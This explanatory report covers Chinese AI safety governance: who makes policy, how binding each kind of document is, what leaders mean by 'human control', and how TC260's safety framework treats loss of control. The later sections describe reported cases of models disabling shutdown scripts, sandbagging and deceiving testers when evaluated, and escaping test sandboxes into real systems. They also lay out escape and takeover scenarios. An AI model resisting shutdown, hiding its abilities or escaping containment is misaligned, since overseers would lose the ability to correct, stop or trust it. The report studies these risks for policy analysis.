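# Chinese government approaches to AI safety oversight: human control, terrorist misuse and a national oversight system

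## Who makes Chinese AI policy, and the words it uses

Since 2023 Chinese leaders, diplomats and regulators have described the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same terms. They say that AI must stay under human control, that governments must stop terrorists from misusing it, and that China needs a national system to oversee its safety. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the state, repeated the demand for human control when he met US President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

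The same words differ greatly in force depending on where they appear. A company that breaks a regulator's rule on chatbots can lose the right to offer its chatbot, but it faces no penalty for disregarding a diplomat's remark on the same subject. Translation is also difficult, because Chinese has one word for both "safety" and "security", and the word for "controllable" has at least three meanings in policy.

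### The Party, the cabinet and the legislature

China has a Party hierarchy and a government hierarchy. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher who maps the AI bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, finds that the Party holds the real power over the government, which it exercises through direct reporting lines and Party committees inside state bodies. He adds that outsiders can see little of how these bodies compete for authority, and that parts of his map are informed speculation.

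The Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of men, runs the Party. The much larger Central Committee meets once or twice a year in a plenum. In *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) counts the documents of these meetings among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise concerned with AI safety.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans. Its 2017 plan set the country's AI ambitions, and its 2025 "AI+" plan aims to spread AI through the economy. In October 2026 it told provincial authorities how to keep AI+ "employment-friendly", as Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. The ministries and agencies below it write most of the detailed requirements for developers.

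The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, passes laws mostly through its Standing Committee, which meets throughout the year. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China sponsors, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee has not passed a general AI law. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, but by late 2024, as Ng recounts, a senior NPC official was suggesting that China apply its existing rules flexibly and try out new policies locally. But in July 2026 the state planning commission promised to speed up work on the law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), and one of its officials again promised faster AI legislation on 3 November, as Báo Mới reports in *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ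 tiêu chuẩn*. Neither announcement included the text of a law.

### The regulators and ministries

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) matters most to companies. It has led the writing and enforcement of binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It is also a Party office. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a translation of a document from eight government bodies, gives both its names, the CAC and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. For most of the past five years, the CAC worried mainly about what it calls "content security", which means keeping AI from undoing the state's controls on online speech. According to Sheehan, its interests have widened in roughly the last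 two years to include psychological harm, AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction).

The CAC guides TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 turns general demands into technical ones that specify what a developer should test, how, and against which list of risks. Sheehan expects its new working group on AI to become important in how China handles the most capable models.

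Sheehan understands that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, coordinates AI policy across the government, but nobody has announced this role and he cannot confirm how it works. The visible evidence is that the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023 and that it runs the AI+ plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the CAC's rules, and its research institutes do much of the testing and certification behind them. The NPC Standing Committee voted to remove MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, on 6 November 2026.

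Two other ministries speak about AI more than they regulate it. The foreign ministry conducts AI diplomacy through its Department of Arms Control, whose head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

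Sheehan observes that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power at home, while the powerful ones often lack the experience or the wish to talk to foreigners. The CAC could change what DeepSeek or Alibaba must test, yet most of what foreigners hear about Chinese AI safety comes from the foreign ministry. The value of the channel reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) will therefore depend partly on which Chinese officials take part.

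### What binds a company and what does not

The table ranks eight kinds of document by their formal force, with the Party resolution on top because laws and ministries follow it.

| Document | An AI example | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Party resolution | Third Plenum resolution, July 2024, which promises an AI safety oversight system | No direct penalty, but officials must act on it, and their rules carry penalties |
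| Law | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since January 2026 | Fines; in serious cases, suspension of business or loss of a licence |
| Departmental rule | Interim measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
| Mandatory standard | Standard for labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025 | The company may not sell or provide the product or service |
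| Recommended standard | Basic safety requirements for generative AI services, 2025 | No penalty as such, but trouble with registration |
| Framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Nothing directly |
| Leader's speech | Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | Nothing in law |
| Diplomatic statement | Foreign ministry spokesman on AI "getting out of control", September 2026 | Nothing |

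Most day-to-day regulation comes from departmental rules. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law mainly sets tasks for the state, such as strengthening ethics norms and risk monitoring, whereas the 2023 measures require a company to register ("file") its model with the regulator before it opens a service to the public. In practice, filing works as permission. This binds even a large foreign firm such as Apple, which obtained approval for its AI features on iPhones in July 2026 but completed registration for tablets and laptops only in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026).

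Ministries also issue "opinions" (意见), which direct officials and industry towards a goal but carry no penalties of their own. Foreign reports easily mistake them for rules. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT published opinions on AI agents, as Geopolitechs recounts in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The Standard overstates their legal rank by describing "rules" that "require" developers to be able to intervene in and block improper agent behaviour. Unlike the opinions, the mandatory standard on agent safety that China has begun to draft would bind companies.

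Article 2 of the Standardization Law distinguishes mandatory standards from recommended ones. In LexisNexis' translation, *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), mandatory standards "must be put in place", while the state merely "encourages the adoption" of recommended ones. The distinction is less sharp in practice. To file a generative AI service, a developer must assess its safety, and Ng found in 2024 that these self-assessments largely followed a TC260 technical document that the committee was turning into a recommended standard. A developer who wants the filing to succeed has little reason to depart from such a document, whatever its formal status.

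Frameworks can also lead to more formal rules. TC260's framework is guidance, but Sheehan describes the list of risks in version 2.0 as the roadmap for batches of new technical standards. Companies also react to signals that have no legal force yet. In October 2026 the commerce ministry published a draft export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The next month Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models and that Alibaba had withheld the internal parameters of its latest flagship. The timing suggests that the draft played a part but doesn't prove it, since these firms had their own reasons to fear that hackers would use their models.

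### Two words that translators must choose between

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the sentence "The company must ensure that its model is *anquan*" has two possible meanings. If the word means "safe", the company has to prevent accidents, such as a model recommending a lethal dose or continuing after an order to stop. If it means "secure", the company has to keep out hackers and thieves and, in the CAC's usage, also keep the model from producing politically forbidden text.

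Official translations don't settle whether the Chinese word means "safety" or "security". The title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates it as "Safety" in the document's name and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's. In February 2023 the government used the English phrase "AI security governance", in AGORA's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023). That October China wanted AI to be "secure, reliable, controllable", and by September 2026 its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was promising AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", in the wording of ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The move from "secure" to "safe" may reflect a translator's choice rather than a change of policy, since the Chinese word is almost certainly the same in both cases.

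The context usually shows which sense of *anquan* a writer means, though sometimes the writer means all of them at once. TC260's list of *anquan* risks includes models that make things up, models that deceive their testers, and foreign governments cutting off China's supply of chips and software. Few English speakers would call the last of these a question of AI safety.

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", can also mean several things. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Hospitals should use controllable AI" could therefore mean that doctors must be able to overrule the system and switch it off, that the authorities must be able to inspect it and order changes, or that no foreign supplier should be able to withdraw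 it. The common phrase "independent and controllable" (自主可控) suggests the third meaning, under which the hospital should buy Chinese. In that sense, a Chinese system that nobody could switch off would still count as controllable.

*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", shares a character with *kekong*, "controllable", but in discussions of AI it refers more narrowly to a system that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. A text that uses *shikong* gives better evidence of worry about runaway AI than one that uses *kekong*, because Chinese technology policy used *kekong* long before that worry arose.

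### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Much of this vocabulary appears in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It is the text Chinese officials cite most often as their country's position on AI. Xi announced it on 18 October 2023 in Beijing at the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of governments in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The ministry addressed it to all countries and invited international organisations, companies, research institutes and individuals to join in.

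The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) consists of suggestions and has no legal force. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as "enacted" and as applying mainly to the private sector, but both labels are misleading. No other government signed it as a treaty, no body enforces it, and a Chinese company cannot be fined for breaching it.

The text has no numbered articles or headings, only eleven proposals. In order, they concern:

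- development that puts people first
- respect for national sovereignty
- AI for good, including restraint in military uses
- equal rights to develop AI, and opposition to exclusive blocs
- testing by level of risk, and human control
- law and privacy
- fairness and non-discrimination
- ethics
- wide participation in governance
- technology for governing AI
- a larger voice for developing countries, with support for discussions at the United Nations about an international AI institution

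One clause calls on research and development entities to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Another, under AI for good, calls for joint work against "misuse and malicious use" of AI by terrorists, extreme forces and transnational criminal groups.

The Initiative is a statement for foreign governments and has no legal force, but it became a starting point for guidance to Chinese developers. TC260 issued the first two versions of its framework to carry out the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

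### Milestones, 2017 to 2026

- **July 2017:** The State Council issues its New Generation AI Development Plan.
- **August 2023:** The interim measures on generative AI services take effect.
- **18 October 2023:** Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **July 2024:** The Third Plenum calls for a system to oversee AI safety.
- **September 2024:** TC260 issues version 1.0 of its framework; version 2.0 follows in 2025.
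- **8 May 2026:** The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT publish their opinions on AI agents.
- **July 2026:** Governments sign the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement, and Xi speaks at the World AI Conference.
- **14 September 2026:** TC260 issues version 3.0 of its framework.
- **September 2026:** Xi and Trump agree to set up an AI safety channel.
- **6 November 2026:** The NPC Standing Committee ratifies the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement.
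- **19 November 2026:** Xi tells Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control.

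## What Chinese leaders mean by human control over AI

Chinese leaders have called for human control over AI since 2023 but have not defined the term, so readers have to infer its meaning from the surrounding words, the speaker's rank and the audience. The main statements, which range from an ambassador's speech in New York to Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, concern more than one kind of control.

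### The statements, 2023 to 2026

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, presented his government's policy at the Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. He addressed other governments and invited speakers, including Jack Clark of the American AI company Anthropic and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhang offered five principles, recorded in English in the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). Under "ethics first", he called for norms and laws to keep AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". Under "safety and controllability", he asked governments to make sure that no risks arise "beyond human control", that machines do not kill on their own, and that people can press a button "at critical moments".

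The English record calls this a "pause button", but the UN's Chinese record has 停止键, a stop button, and China Daily (2023) also translated it as "stop button". The difference matters because a company that pauses a model may intend to resume it soon. Zhang used 掌控, to have something in one's grasp, for "human control", and said that humans must have it. This ties the phrase more firmly to people than the usual term *kekong* does.

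The Global AI Governance Initiative followed three months later. Its clause on human control assigns the duty to research and development entities, but does not specify which humans should have control or what they must be able to do with it.

On 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned foreign politicians and executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. He said China was ready to discuss "robust rules" at the United Nations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The passage MIRI quotes does not mention human control.

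In April 2025 the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials that includes the Standing Committee, held a study session on AI. At these regular sessions, an expert lectures and Xi gives instructions. State media published only a summary, in which Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He also used "controllable" in a second sense when he asked for "independent and controllable" AI chips and software, meaning ones free of foreign suppliers.

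Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai is the fullest public statement on human control. The presidents or prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke at the same ceremony, and Ding and Cai Qi attended. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), Xi said that countries needed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also asked them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Zhang had used the image of a runaway horse, and Xi promised that Chinese rules would let "this fine steed of AI" gallop "with both speed and stability".

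The Chinese for "loss of control" is *shikong* (失控), the narrower word. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in the DigiChina forum on the speech, calls this Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. In January 2026, at another Politburo study session, he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general. Arcesati also notes his phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks would come from the model itself, such as a flaw in its design, and secondary risks from its effects on the world. She thinks the distinction may show that Xi worries about how models behave, but she doubts that he shares the fear of some foreign researchers that an AI will pursue goals its makers never intended.

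In the official English version, Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety" instead. Both words translate the Chinese *anquan*.

The summary of the speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps Xi's sentence on human control but omits the one on loss of control. It also leaves out the steed metaphor and the remark that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity". The ministry was shortening a long speech, so the omissions may mean little, but a diplomat who relied on the summary would have missed the newest thing Xi said about AI risk.

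At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for the two governments to communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump replied that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI.

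### Four kinds of control

"Control" in these statements can mean that operators can stop a system, that a person must make the final decision on whatever the system proposes, that the state directs what AI says and does, or that China can build and run AI without foreign technology. A government could achieve any one of these without the others.

| Statement | Kind of control | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
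| Zhang Jun, July 2023 | Operators can stop a system; a person decides | The stop button; the demand that machines never kill on their own |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Probably that operators can stop a system | The duty falls on developers, who can build in ways to halt or correct a model |
| Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | None directly | He spoke of rivalry between states and of UN rules |
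| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | The state directs AI; China needs no foreign technology | Monitoring and emergency response; domestic chips and software |
| Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | Operators can stop a system; the state directs AI | "Loss of control"; laws, monitoring and emergency response |
| Xi to Trump, September and November 2026 | Unclear | He repeated the phrase without adding who controls what |

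Zhang also asked that countries be free to build AI governance systems "in line with their own national conditions". That could allow a government to decide what chatbots may say. The United States raised this concern at the same meeting, warning against using AI to censor or repress people, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*.

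Xi's July speech is harder to classify. An emergency response system could shut down an AI agent that has begun copying itself onto other companies' servers or take a chatbot offline for insulting a Party leader, and Xi did not limit the system to either use. He also said that AI should not "erode or undermine" the diversity of civilisations, which a government could cite to justify rules on content. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, doubts that Beijing would extend this respect for diversity to Taiwan, which is building a language model using its own government data and traditional Chinese characters.

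Right after the sentence on human control in his July 2026 speech, Xi raised a complaint about foreign technology, asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) sets this beside Washington's limits on exports of advanced chips. Xi was asking foreigners for something closer to access to American chips, whereas in April 2025 he had asked his colleagues for independence from them.

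Xi's own words give the least support to the demand that a person make the final decision. The best evidence comes from an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before the July speech. Arcesati reads it as leaning towards a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgment and power as people come to rely on machines. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but neither government put this in a written statement.

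### A disobedient chatbot and an inattentive supervisor

Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs a chatbot that does exactly what its engineers tell it, and that they can correct within minutes or switch off at will. A student asks it about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and gets an accurate answer. An engineer would say the chatbot is still under control, but the Cyberspace Administration of China would disagree, because the 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The company can lose its permission to offer the service. An industrial planner might also object if the chatbot were built on a foreign model, because the supplier could withdraw it.

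The reverse case is more worrying, because a chatbot could pass every censorship test and still resist correction by its developer. A regulator who checked only its answers would approve it. So even if the CAC enforces strict content rules well, outsiders learn little from them about whether anyone could stop a dangerous system.

Suppose a shipping firm uses an AI agent to book cargo, pay suppliers and change delivery routes. An employee has to approve each step. In the first week she reads every request. By the third month she gets 400 a day, all of the earlier ones have been fine, and she clicks "approve" without looking. The agent is then making the decisions in practice, but the firm's records will show that a person approved each one, including the mistakes.

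The employee can also still press the stop button, but she no longer knows when to. Zhang's phrase about pressing the button "at critical moments" assumes that somebody recognises those moments. Testing AI systems for as long as they are in use, as he asked, would help people recognise them, and so would the monitoring and early warning that Xi requested. A rule that only required human approval would not help, because the shipping firm already complies with it.

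The phrase "human control" means different things in the two cases. A Chinese official and an American official could both sign a statement promising human control, the first thinking of the chatbot and the second of the agent, and they might not discover until later how little they had agreed on.

### How sincerely they mean it

MIRI's memo of July 2026 treats the statements as signs that China really wants to coordinate with other governments on AI, and traces this willingness back to 2017. Its best evidence is that officials at many levels, from an ambassador to Xi himself, have made such statements over several years. It also cites things China has agreed to, including the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a 2023 British summit on AI safety, and Xi's 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. MIRI also quotes Chinese scientists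 who speak far more bluntly than any official. Zeng Yi told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short or the long term, and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, has warned of "existential risks".

Events since the memo give this reading some support. At the White House in September, Xi named AI first among the matters the two countries should discuss. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing worry in China about whether either government could contain the technology. The two governments then agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

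But MIRI's memo quotes selectively. In its excerpt from Zhang's speech, an ellipsis replaces his request that each country be free to govern AI in its own way. Its excerpt from Xi stops just before he objects to national security arguments. Both cuts remove conditions that China attaches to cooperation, so an American negotiator who relied on the memo would be unprepared for them. The scientists Zeng and Yao are also weaker evidence than they seem. They help to lead a Chinese AI safety institute and people listen to them, but they don't decide what DeepSeek may release. China's conduct also counts against the memo. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". All this suggests that China is offering less than MIRI hopes for, but it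 doesn't prove bad faith, since governments usually attach conditions to offers they mean.

On a more sceptical reading, "human control" mainly means control by the Party. Remarks by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, in September 2026 lend support to this reading. He described AI as a direct threat to China's political and ideological security and warned that hostile forces could use it to invent political rumours. The policy analyst Kyle Chan makes a milder version of the case in *China is scared of AI* (2026). He writes that Chinese policymakers worry less about human extinction than about fake videos of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, children who grow dependent on AI companions, and unrest. He adds that they think AI is still a long way from being able to improve itself rapidly, partly because Chinese companies have less computing power. Thompson (2026),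 in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several American experts had long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AI as capable as humans is near and will change everything.

Other sceptics see the talk of human control as diplomacy. Xi gave his July speech the day after 29 countries signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, and in it he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, sees the organisation as a way to compete with Western-led bodies and draw poorer countries towards Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, writes in the DigiChina forum that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are close to the best, she argues, China's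 leaders gain by showing that they share foreign audiences' fears. Lu leaves open whether this is strategy or opportunism.

Two facts suggest that Xi does not speak of control only to please foreigners. He first warned about losing control of technology at a Politburo session, to a domestic audience. And when the foreign ministry summarised his July speech for foreigners, it left out the sentence that would have impressed Western safety researchers most. A government that wanted to advertise its fear of runaway AI would be unlikely to cut that sentence, unless nobody at the ministry noticed its importance.

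The argument from Party control has a different weakness. A party anxious to control 1.4 billion people has good reason to fear a machine it cannot control. The same official can support censorship and fear runaway AI, so evidence of the first does not count against the second. Chan himself sees limited signs that Beijing has begun to take large-scale dangers more seriously, starting with cyberattacks.

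Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, rejects the choice between control by humanity and control by the Party, and argued in the Financial Times in November 2026 that Western commentators overlook the range of views on AI inside China. She agrees that censorship is central to Chinese regulation. But she says officials also respond to public anger, as when taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars, and courts have ruled for workers who lost their jobs to AI. In September, a body linked to the CAC published a report on the risks of advanced AI, including a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. Sacks thinks a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European document.

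Schaefer takes a similar view in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, arguing that China takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. This explains how the foreign ministry could call for human control and mock the idea of a slowdown in the same month. If the danger is badly supervised AI, the remedy is supervision, and China can supervise its companies while they catch up.

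This account fits the evidence better than the other two, but it is also harder to test. Nearly every large government contains several views, and listing them does not show which one wins when they conflict. Much of Sacks's evidence concerns jobs, liability and emotional harm. It shows that Chinese officials respond to more than ideology, but not that they are ready to stop a powerful model that makes money and offends nobody. Sacks also has a stake in the conclusion, because she is arguing against Americans who cite Chinese indifference as a reason to avoid regulation.

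A new rule could be better evidence than another speech of whether Chinese leaders fear runaway AI, depending on what the rule is for. Censorship rules protect the Party, and limits on exporting models may protect Chinese know-how, so neither is strong evidence of that fear. It would be stronger evidence if a Chinese regulator delayed a profitable, politically obedient model because its developer could not show that people would be able to stop it. Schaefer expected in July that Xi's speech would lead to more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Arcesati was more cautious, waiting to see whether the speech led to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

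## Loss of control in China's safety frameworks and agent rules

Engineers can't act on the instruction "keep AI under human control" until someone specifies the risks, their severity and the remedies. In China, the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has done most of this work in its AI Safety Governance Framework, releasing a new version every September since 2024. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies added a policy on AI agents, which, like the framework, is not binding on companies.

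### Three versions in three years

TC260 released all three versions during the national cybersecurity week. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC arranged the first release, on 9 September 2024, and keeps its influence over AI policy through the yearly updates.

The drafters come from government, research and industry. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) lists professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies among the contributors to version 2.0. For version 3.0, Xinhua names a state research academy for cyberspace and the CAC's own data and technology centre. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, counts 26 institutes, universities and companies in all. So some of the firms meant to follow the advice also helped to write it. They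 know what engineers can realistically do, but they also benefit if the advice costs little to follow.

In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that regulators may still use version 3.0 as a benchmark when overseeing AI products.

Version 1.0 divided risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and application risks, which come from how people use it. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, which are the wider effects on society, and version 3.0 keeps all three classes. For example, if a bank's chatbot invents an interest rate, that is an inherent risk. If a fraudster uses the chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners, that is an application risk. If the bank replaces its clerks with the chatbot, that is a derivative risk.

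In the English edition of version 3.0, TC260 translates the Chinese word 衍生 as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. Xi used the same word in July 2026 when he spoke of "inherent and secondary risks". His phrase may show less about his own worries than Rebecca Arcesati supposed, because TC260 was already using these names for categories of risk in 2025.

### How the warning changed

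TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has one short entry on AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future". According to the English text, AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) words this more cautiously, saying that nobody can rule out such a future and that the AI would compete with humans for control.

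Most of these steps would make a system harder to stop. An AI that had rented its own servers would keep running after its developer cut the power, and if it had copied itself, the copy would remain after the original was deleted. Self-awareness fits the list less well, because a program can copy itself without being conscious and regulators have no accepted test for consciousness.

TC260 placed this entry under "ethical risks", beside discrimination and changing attitudes to work, childbearing and education. It offered two technical remedies for these risks. Developers should check training data and outputs for discrimination, and AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have emergency controls. This advice would help a power company switch off a faulty system, but it doesn't cover how a laboratory could detect that a model in training had begun to copy itself.

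Version 2.0 adds a new first step to the loss-of-control scenario. As Channel NewsAsia describes it, AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then gather resources, replicate and seek power. A developer who expects slow progress can wait for small warning signs and respond to each one, but after a leap the first sign might already be serious. If the leap happened during training, monitoring the finished product would come too late.

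Version 2.0 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. An expert commentary later posted on the CAC's website explained the principle as a guard against dangers to human survival and development. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also saw growing Chinese concern about loss of control in this version, along with concern about people abusing open-source models.

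By version 3.0, TC260 described part of this risk as already present. In the preface, it writes that AI shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and improve themselves. The worry is that AI systems could help to build better ones, which would then help to build the next, with each round taking less time until people can no longer follow what is changing. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control, but says only that the question needs attention and vigilance.

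| Version | Released | Classes of risk | New on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Inherent, application | A future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Inherent, application, derivative | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Inherent, application, derivative | AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement; some models have resisted shutdown |

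### Loss of control in version 3.0

Loss of control now appears in all three classes of risk. The derivative class includes the possibility that AI escapes human control altogether. The application class includes agents that attack a computer system without being told to while pursuing a legitimate goal. The most telling change is in the inherent class, where TC260 describes models that break rules to finish a task, take permissions or resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

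Two years earlier, TC260 treated an AI taking outside resources as a future possibility and discussed it under ethics. This behavior is now listed as a technical flaw, alongside models making things up. Engineers can do more about it as a flaw, because they can test for it, record how often it occurs and try to reduce it.

TC260 supports the entry with a box of examples. Some models that received a shutdown command kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of isolated test environments to improve their scores and intruded into real systems. TC260 names no company, but the last example closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, which Channel NewsAsia attributes to escaped OpenAI agents.

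TC260 draws these examples from unnamed industry reports and does not present them as its own tests. Chinese standard-setters take foreign findings seriously enough to put them in an official document, but the examples don't establish how often Chinese models behave the same way.

The principle on preventing loss of control, now numbered 1.5, begins with agents, whose runaway behaviour TC260 calls a "prominent" risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. Xi gave the Politburo the same list, in the same order, in April 2025. In version 1.0, another principle called for prompt action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development. But TC260 still calls the development of AI the first priority, as it did in 2024, and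 it recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies may try new products and make mistakes.

The Chinese word *shikong* has also come to cover more ordinary failures. In its pages on robots, TC260 uses it for a single machine that goes out of control in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles and sets off a chain of failures. Readers of a Chinese standard therefore have to check whether *shikong* refers to a model that resists its developers or a machine that malfunctions.

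### Grading the risk and managing the agent

The principles in Version 3.0 base the level of protection a system needs on where people use it, how intelligent it is, and how widely it operates. According to OhmyNews, Appendix 1 sorts risks into five grades, and detailed rules for each industry are to follow. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* shows that TC260 had already introduced grading principles in 2025, although OhmyNews presents the five grades as new.

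The factors work well for finished products. A model that summarises novels for ten readers deserves less scrutiny than the same model advising ten million patients. They work less well for an exceptionally capable model that is still in the laboratory because the company has only just trained it and has not decided how to use it. With no customers and no application, the model would rate low on two of the three factors, yet this may be when a leap of the kind described in version 2.0 occurs. To give the model a high grade, the evaluator would have to let intelligence outweigh the other two factors.

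Appendix 2, on agents, is the longest of the three appendices and takes up nine of the document's 48 Chinese pages. OhmyNews compares the appendix's safeguards to how a company manages staff, from hiring to departure.

Each agent receives its own identity so that investigators can tell which agent did what. If five agents share one employee's password and one deletes some files, the records will show only that the employee's account deleted them.

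An AI agent receives only the privileges its task requires. For example, a customer service agent that answers questions about deliveries needs permission to read orders but not to issue refunds.

A person must approve high-risk operations before the agent carries them out.

When the company retires the agent, it must revoke the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. Otherwise, an agent that the company stopped using in March could still have a working password in June.

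The appendix reflects a change in Chinese regulation that Huxiu's *AI治理正从回答转向执行* (2026) describes as a move from controlling what AI outputs to controlling what it does. According to the article, version 3.0 covers agents from design through planning, tool use and memory to shutdown. Censorship rules are of little help in supervising agents' actions, because an agent may wire a company's savings to a stranger without producing any forbidden text.

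### The agent policy of May 2026

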